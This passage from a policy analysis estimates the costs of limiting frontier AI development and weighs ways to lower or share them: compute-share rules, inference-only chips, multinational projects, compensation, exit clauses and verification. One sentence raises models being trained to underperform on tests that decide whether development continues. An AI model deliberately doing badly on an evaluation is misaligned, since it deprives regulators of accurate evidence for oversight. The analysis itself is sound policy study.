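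A frightening incident can triple a government's estimate of the risk in a day, while investment takes two years to triple the cost. But the incidents of 2026 led to voluntary audits and requests for testing, not to a limit on training, and two months after the accord Trump still opposed robust regulation. The public can also demand measures that supporters of a training limit would not choose. Townhall, for example, wants developers to commit at least 75% of their computing to customers and outside researchers. Anthropic would then have to cut research from about two-thirds of its computing to a quarter, but could still do one very large training run.

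Investment and the demand for limits rose together in 2026, so the evidence from that year does not show that governments become less willing to act as investment grows. Barnett's case is stronger when its economic and technical parts are taken together. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has a copy can run it on a few. If the incident that convinces governments to act involves a model that is already dangerous, a limit on training will come too late. Governments would also have to monitor or restrict inference, and perhaps switch off chips whose use they could not verify, which would cost far more than an earlier limit on training.

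Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He therefore recommends cheaper steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, which would keep a limit possible later without imposing one now.

### Terms that suit Washington or Beijing

The most detailed recent proposal for an agreement between the United States and China is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Under the plan, both countries would pause frontier research for a couple of years while they put safeguards in place. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group was "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Semafor also argues that existing models could support years of growth, which would lower the cost of the pause.

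The main objection is that the American and Chinese governments may not accept the same terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. These terms might persuade the Chinese government to sign, but they are the ones the American government is most likely to refuse. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, the Chinese government would see it as a way of holding China back.

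Whether the United States and China could agree on terms depends on how much each government fears the technology. Suppose the American lead is seven months and the US government thinks the added safety is worth giving up two of them. It will accept any agreement that leaves it at least five months ahead. If China will sign only an agreement that cuts the lead to three months or less, no agreement is possible. If both governments were more afraid, the United States might accept a lead as short as two months and China might tolerate one as long as six, so both could accept any lead in that range.

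Friedman argues that verification cannot create such a range if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. This is too strong, because a government that trusts the inspections will count on more of the promised safety and may give up more of its lead to get it. But he is right that inspections can't help much if a government doubts the danger. Finke similarly argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because their leaders strongly believed in the danger. President John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Trump's statements suggest far less concern about AI.

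Greater fear of AI might not persuade China to accept an international project. Friedman thinks its leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI from a project that exposed their research and constrained their military. He infers this from the Communist Party's interest in self-reliance. India took a similar position in 1948, when it supported inspection but refused international ownership of its ore.

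One side might also stop benefiting from the terms after both had signed. If China learned to make enough advanced chips, for example, access to American ones would be worth less to it. Friedman reports that, in Plan A's own analysis, the agreement has roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A government that believed this estimate might give up its lead in the first few years without being able to count on a full decade of protection.

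Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all help make advanced chips, would also bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. An American president would need Congress to provide money and pass legislation, the Senate to approve any formal treaty, and the courts to uphold controls on private data centres.

Friedman would begin with narrow commitments such as hotlines, notifications, human control over nuclear decisions and limited access to civilian data centres. The US–China dialogue fits this first step, since it already includes a warning channel and an understanding about military decisions. Barnett is more hopeful about intrusive inspection, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it at nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those treaties limited weapons that both governments already had in large numbers, and didn't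 require either side to help the other catch up in a commercial industry.

Small steps postpone the dispute over the American lead and let each government test whether the other keeps its word. But they take time, and if algorithms keep improving and chips keep spreading in the meantime, a later agreement will need stricter limits and more intrusive inspections to provide the same protection.

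## Ways to lower or share the cost

Governments that can't agree to a limit on AI at its full cost may still accept one that costs them less. An agreement can let companies keep earning money from existing models, share the results of reserved work among countries, and give members a right to leave. These changes usually shift the cost to someone else or leave other members with less protection, and rarely eliminate it.

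### Selling more of what already exists

A developer that has to cut its research can use the freed chips to serve customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes making this compulsory in the United States and recommends broadly similar rules for an international agreement. A developer would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for research that makes models more capable.

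Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If nearly all of that research was aimed at better models, the rule would have cut the compute for that work about tenfold, from roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents to 85,000. The real cut might be smaller, because published safety research can also help developers build stronger models. The AI Futures Project assumes this help is worth another 5% of compute, which would make the cut about fivefold. Its head, Kokotajlo, also suggests a milder rule that would leave 20% of compute for all research and development, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

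The rule protects income from existing models, though investors would still lose much of the growth they paid for. OpenAI would have had 40% more computing to sell in 2025. Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its computing bill on customers in the first half of 2026, would have had about 2.6 times as much to sell as it did, though it might have had to lower its prices to sell it all. Developers would still pay for the safety research. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a quarter of its computing costs about $10 billion a year, part of which would replace what it already spends on safety work.

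A fixed share of chips is a weak limit on a company that keeps buying more. If OpenAI ran no experiments at the same time, it could train a model the size of Grok 4 on 85,000 H100s in about 70 days, by the optimistic conversion that Scher and colleagues use. If its capacity tripled every year, then after about two years 5% of that capacity would match the half it originally used for research. The AI Futures Project would therefore measure the models' capabilities and tighten the limits if the models improve too fast.

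Developers could also disguise research as work for customers. For example, a developer could sell computing to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would give auditors the same access as employees have.

The publication requirement is meant to help because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability work. A developer that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods if they had to publish them, which would make their work less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% minimum, allow some secrets, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

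Strict limits would begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering. The project's members give median forecasts for this between 2027 and 2030. They concede that a fixed share would gain most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low, when the time is less valuable. They also estimate that China would catch up about a year after a complete American halt, so a rule in the United States alone could gain about a year. An international rule might gain many years.

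### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of the Berkeley researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised it in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would gradually retire their older chips. The group thinks the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

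An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. In the most extreme version, the manufacturer builds one approved model's parameters into the circuits, so nobody can adjust them. This could also make the model cheaper to run, because an ordinary chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for every token it produces. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) claims that wiring them in could improve efficiency about 1,000-fold. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) is more cautious about the gain, since a chip with fixed parameters must still move other data, including its record of the text so far.

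A chip built for one model is a poor investment today because the model goes out of date within months. Under a pause, the chip could stay useful for years. The pause would hurt developers but help companies that make or use these chips, and chip factories would keep their customers.

The owners of existing chips would bear a large part of the cost. The 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would cost about $510 billion to $680 billion to install, at $38 billion a gigawatt and OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. The weakest assumption in this estimate is that older sites cost as much per chip as new ones. Phasing out the chips at the normal pace of replacement would cost far less than the installation cost, because the buildings would remain useful and owners replace their chips every few years anyway. Scrapping the chips immediately would waste much of the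 investment.

Some current inference chips would not qualify, because engineers could probably adapt them for training without much effort (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). The paper rates credible inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Until then, inspectors would have to find and monitor the existing chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian argues that inspectors could find most of these chips through sales and tax records, because a business that hides expensive equipment from tax authorities loses large deductions.

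Fithian is optimistic mainly because a violation would be so large that it would be very hard to hide. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra at its Texas site. If those were 100,000 Nvidia GB200s working at 30% of their peak speed, the run used about 8×10^26 to 1.2×10^27 FLOP, close to the highest proposed line.

Secretly training a frontier model would get easier as training methods improved. If the computing needed fell threefold a year, the same run would take about 400 chips after five years and two chips after ten. The smallest site that outsiders can usually detect has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For the run to still need that many after a decade, efficiency could improve by no more than about 40% a year. The pause might itself slow these gains, but a ten-year pause looks doubtful without some restriction on efficiency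 research as well, which would bring back the harm to science that the chips were supposed to avoid.

Inference can also contribute to that research. Holliday says models on these chips could not improve themselves by training successors. But they could still look for better training algorithms, which someone with hidden chips could then use. This is one reason *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) allows restrictions on inference too.

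The Berkeley group suggests reducing the loss to science through internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A preserve the size of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer could complete about 100 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, or ten of 10^25, enough for many models like Evo 2 or Apertus. Renting the chips at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million to $280 million a year, excluding staff. The hourly price is the weakest assumption, because these chips are faster than the H100 and could cost more.

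Several governments could easily share that cost, but they might find it harder to agree on who gets access. A university could lose access if its government fell out with the host country, and a team could lose it if its work looked too general. The preserve would also hold some of the last chips that could legally be used for training, so its managers would have to prevent visitors from using a medical or climate project to test methods for frontier models.

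Eichengreen and his co-authors warn in Mint that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them. Hardwired chips would make this worse for customers. A hospital that bought chips containing one company's model would have to replace its hardware to switch to another company's, and a new developer would have no chips to train a rival on. Regulators could require several approved models from different owners and cap the licence fee for each chip, but they would have to do this before customers bought the hardware.

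### Sharing development or promising access

Cheaper inference doesn't help a government that wants to influence future models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies. The project would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield would also let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A country outside the project could therefore still get advanced chips by accepting the rules.

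*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have skilled researchers and some computing but can't afford a frontier programme alone. They would pool money, chips and staff. Members might contribute in proportion to their means, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN, and receive licences to the resulting models.

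Abecassis and colleagues project, by rough extrapolation, that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. Ten countries splitting this equally would each pay about $2.1 billion, which is still more than four times the budget of South Korea's model project. Members would also have to pay for staff and experiments, and for a larger cluster later if the frontier kept advancing.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States, China and other countries would keep regulating their own companies, but developers would publish nearly all their AI research. Slower progress would give developers elsewhere time to use that research. Kokotajlo expects companies in several countries to reach the level at which the plan pauses AI development, so customers could choose between similar products.

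| Design | What a state without a frontier developer could get | Who controls the access | Who bears the cost | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied project (Belfield) | A role in the project if it is an ally, or chips if it accepts the rules | Mostly the United States and its allies | Participating governments and companies | Rivals that see it as an American bloc |
| Multinational project (Abecassis and colleagues) | Licences and a share in decisions | The members | The members, in money, chips or staff | A frontier that moves faster than their budgets |
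| Published research (Plan A) | Methods it can use to build its own models | Nobody once the methods are public, though chip suppliers still control hardware | Leading developers, which lose their secrets | Leaders that refuse to publish, or cheats that use what they publish |

The multinational project conflicts with a general ban because it would be a new frontier developer. Its 2028 training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion, enough at ordinary rental prices for a run above 10^27 FLOP. The project could lower the cost of an agreement only if the agreement exempted it or made it the international body allowed to do reserved work. The United States and China might then object to a body they did not control.

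Plan A offers the most independence to a country that has engineers and enough chips. It offers much less to a country with neither, which would have to buy the products of whoever used the research. Publication also helps anyone who wants to break the agreement. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Plan A also proposes slowing algorithmic progress, but open publication makes the critic's scenario more likely than secrecy would.

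### Would a promise of access be enough?

Nuclear fuel guarantees have a discouraging record, since no country is known to have dropped serious enrichment plans in return for access to a fuel bank.

Governments have good reason to distrust a promise of AI access too. Abecassis and colleagues point out that even open-weight models can carry licences that prohibit military use. The export control that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 came in a private letter from the US Commerce Department, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, and it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A company's promise of access would not have protected customers from that order.

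A copy of a model gives better protection than a promise of service. It resembles a stockpile of reactor fuel, except that using it does not exhaust it. The copy would normally fall behind newer models within months, but an agreement that freezes progress would make it more valuable by keeping it close to the best available.

Extra copies of the model would increase the risk of theft. Chips with the model hardwired into them might help, because a country could own and run them without being able to easily copy or alter the model's parameters. Suppliers could still refuse to replace the chips when they wore out, so a cautious government would want spares.

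If an international body kept improving its models, members would need a right to each new version. India's dispute over plutonium in 1956 suggests that they would want each version to go automatically to every member that meets published conditions, rather than have a committee decide each time.

Such terms could satisfy a government like that of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment in 2009. They would probably not satisfy one that wants military independence or equal status, which are likely among the reasons Brazil and South Korea want to make their own nuclear fuel. A vote in a shared project would address equality better than guaranteed service would, but it would not give a government a model it could develop in secret for its own armed forces.

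### Compensation

Governments could also compensate those who lose from an agreement. The cost depends mostly on whether they cover expected profits or only contracts that the agreement makes useless.

A permanent freeze would put $900 billion to $1.14 trillion of Anthropic's listing value at risk, by the earlier estimate. If the same proportion of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation depends on growth, compensating both companies' investors in full would cost about $1.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion, or 5 to 6% of annual US output. This is a rough guess because OpenAI's finances differ from Anthropic's. Taxpayers would also be compensating investors for profits that might never have come.

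Helping Anthropic with its contracts would cost much less. A government could lend it the roughly $32 billion it might lack in the first year of a freeze, let it resell unused capacity, or pay its suppliers only for the capacity they couldn't rent to others. The final bill might be small if demand for inference stayed high. Shareholders would still lose the growth they expected, which would give them reason to lobby against the agreement.

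A promise to cover contracts could encourage companies to sign more of them before the agreement took effect. Governments would need to exclude contracts signed after a cutoff date, ideally one before they announced the scheme. Payments between countries would also be difficult. The United States could compensate its own companies, but Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept a scheme that paid American investors for a lead China wanted to close. For countries with few companies to compensate, access to chips or models might be easier to negotiate than cash.

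### Lines that can move

A limit costs less if it bans an activity only while that activity is dangerous. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI, with an outline for American legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the law could either cap the computing power companies use to improve their models, or stop them from training and using models above a certain capability until their safeguards were good enough. Amodei prefers the second option. He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to develop its successors.

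One such wait would cost much less than a permanent limit. If it postponed all of Anthropic's expected growth by 60 to 90 days, the company would lose about $14 billion to $26 billion in present value, at a 10% discount rate. Repeated waits would increase the loss, and a regulator could extend them. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

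Anthropic also said it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. At its third-quarter rate of spending, six weeks of idle research chips would cost about $3 billion. The direct loss was probably lower because the company continued smaller experiments and moved staff to safety work.

OpenAI answered the same day with a proposal for adjustable caps on how far AI may surpass humans. A developer would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate the score differently, which makes it a poor basis for a shared limit. Developers might also train models to do badly on a test if the result decides whether development may continue.

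IFP, a Washington think tank, would wait for evidence of danger before imposing costs. If automated AI research crossed a set threshold, developers would have incentives to move staff and computing to safety work or new applications. Waiting would avoid a slowdown if the danger never appeared. But regulators would need to recognise that the threshold had been crossed and act quickly, perhaps while AI was already speeding up its own development.

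Complicated rules could hurt small companies more than the leaders. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies can afford them. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal partly avoids this problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The thresholds would be open to review at least once a year. They would spare most newcomers, but would give a company close to the revenue limit a reason to stay below it.

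### What an exit clause gives and takes away

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A right to leave early lowers the expected cost of joining. Suppose a limit costs a country 1% of output a year for ten years, and its government expects to learn after two years whether the danger is real, with even odds. Without an exit clause, the country would lose 10% of a year's output. If it can leave on four months' notice, it would lose about 2.3% if the danger is not real and 10% if it is. The expected cost is then about 6.2%, almost two-fifths lower than without the clause.

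The other members get less assurance in return. If the danger is real but each of two governments has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it isn't, there is a 36% chance that at least one will leave. The other would then have to choose between racing and falling behind. Companies might also prepare for the end date by stockpiling chips and data, which would make the race faster when it resumed.

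None of the past treaties that Finke surveyed sets out conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Several allow a country to leave because of extraordinary events, and the United States used such a clause to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

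How much notice is safe depends on how high the line is set. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that stronger models speed up the development of their successors, so a country that breaks away from a higher line needs less time to reach a dangerous capability. A high line is easier to accept but gives the other members little time to respond. Four months' notice might be adequate for a line at 10^24 FLOP but far too short for one at 10^27.

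Physical limits can restore some of the assurance lost when members can legally leave an agreement. A country whose chips could only run inference could leave the hardwired pause at any time, but would need new chips before it could train a frontier model. Plan A would have countries destroy the data centres they had built after the agreement if its agreement collapsed, so that nobody could use the extra capacity to race. Three years of construction at the 2026 rate of nearly $700 billion a year would put about $2 trillion at stake. That would discourage members from breaking the agreement, but it might also discourage investors from building data centres under it. A government that had decided to race would also have a strong reason to keep its data centres.

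### What verification would cost

All these designs depend on verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The most useful cost estimate comes from Plan A, where Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is $38 million to $380 million for a one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion.

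The same percentages of the total capital expenditure expected for 2026, nearly $700 billion, come to $0.7 billion to $7 billion a year. The table compares this with the share of that expenditure supporting the reserved activity.

| Reserved activity | Share of 2026 capital expenditure | Verification as a percentage of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $13 billion to $17 billion | 4 to 54% |
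| All research by the five leading US developers | $130 billion to $180 billion | 0.4 to 5% |

Verification looks cheap compared with total spending on frontier research, but it could be expensive compared with spending on final training runs alone, because inspectors have to check every large site for forbidden runs. The weakest input to this estimate is the percentage that verification would add to the cost of each data centre. That figure comes from supporters of the plan, and much of the equipment is still under development. It also leaves out the cost of intelligence work and the loss if inspectors learned trade secrets.

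Inspectors and auditors would add less to the cost. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. If that is right, Anthropic is paying $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of what it now spends on computing.

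Being unprepared could cost far more than any of this. The AI Futures Project warns that if countries agreed to a pause before they could reliably verify it, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, switching off 80% of the chips running at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $350 million to $920 million a day. After one to three weeks, the total would match a $7 billion outlay on verification equipment.
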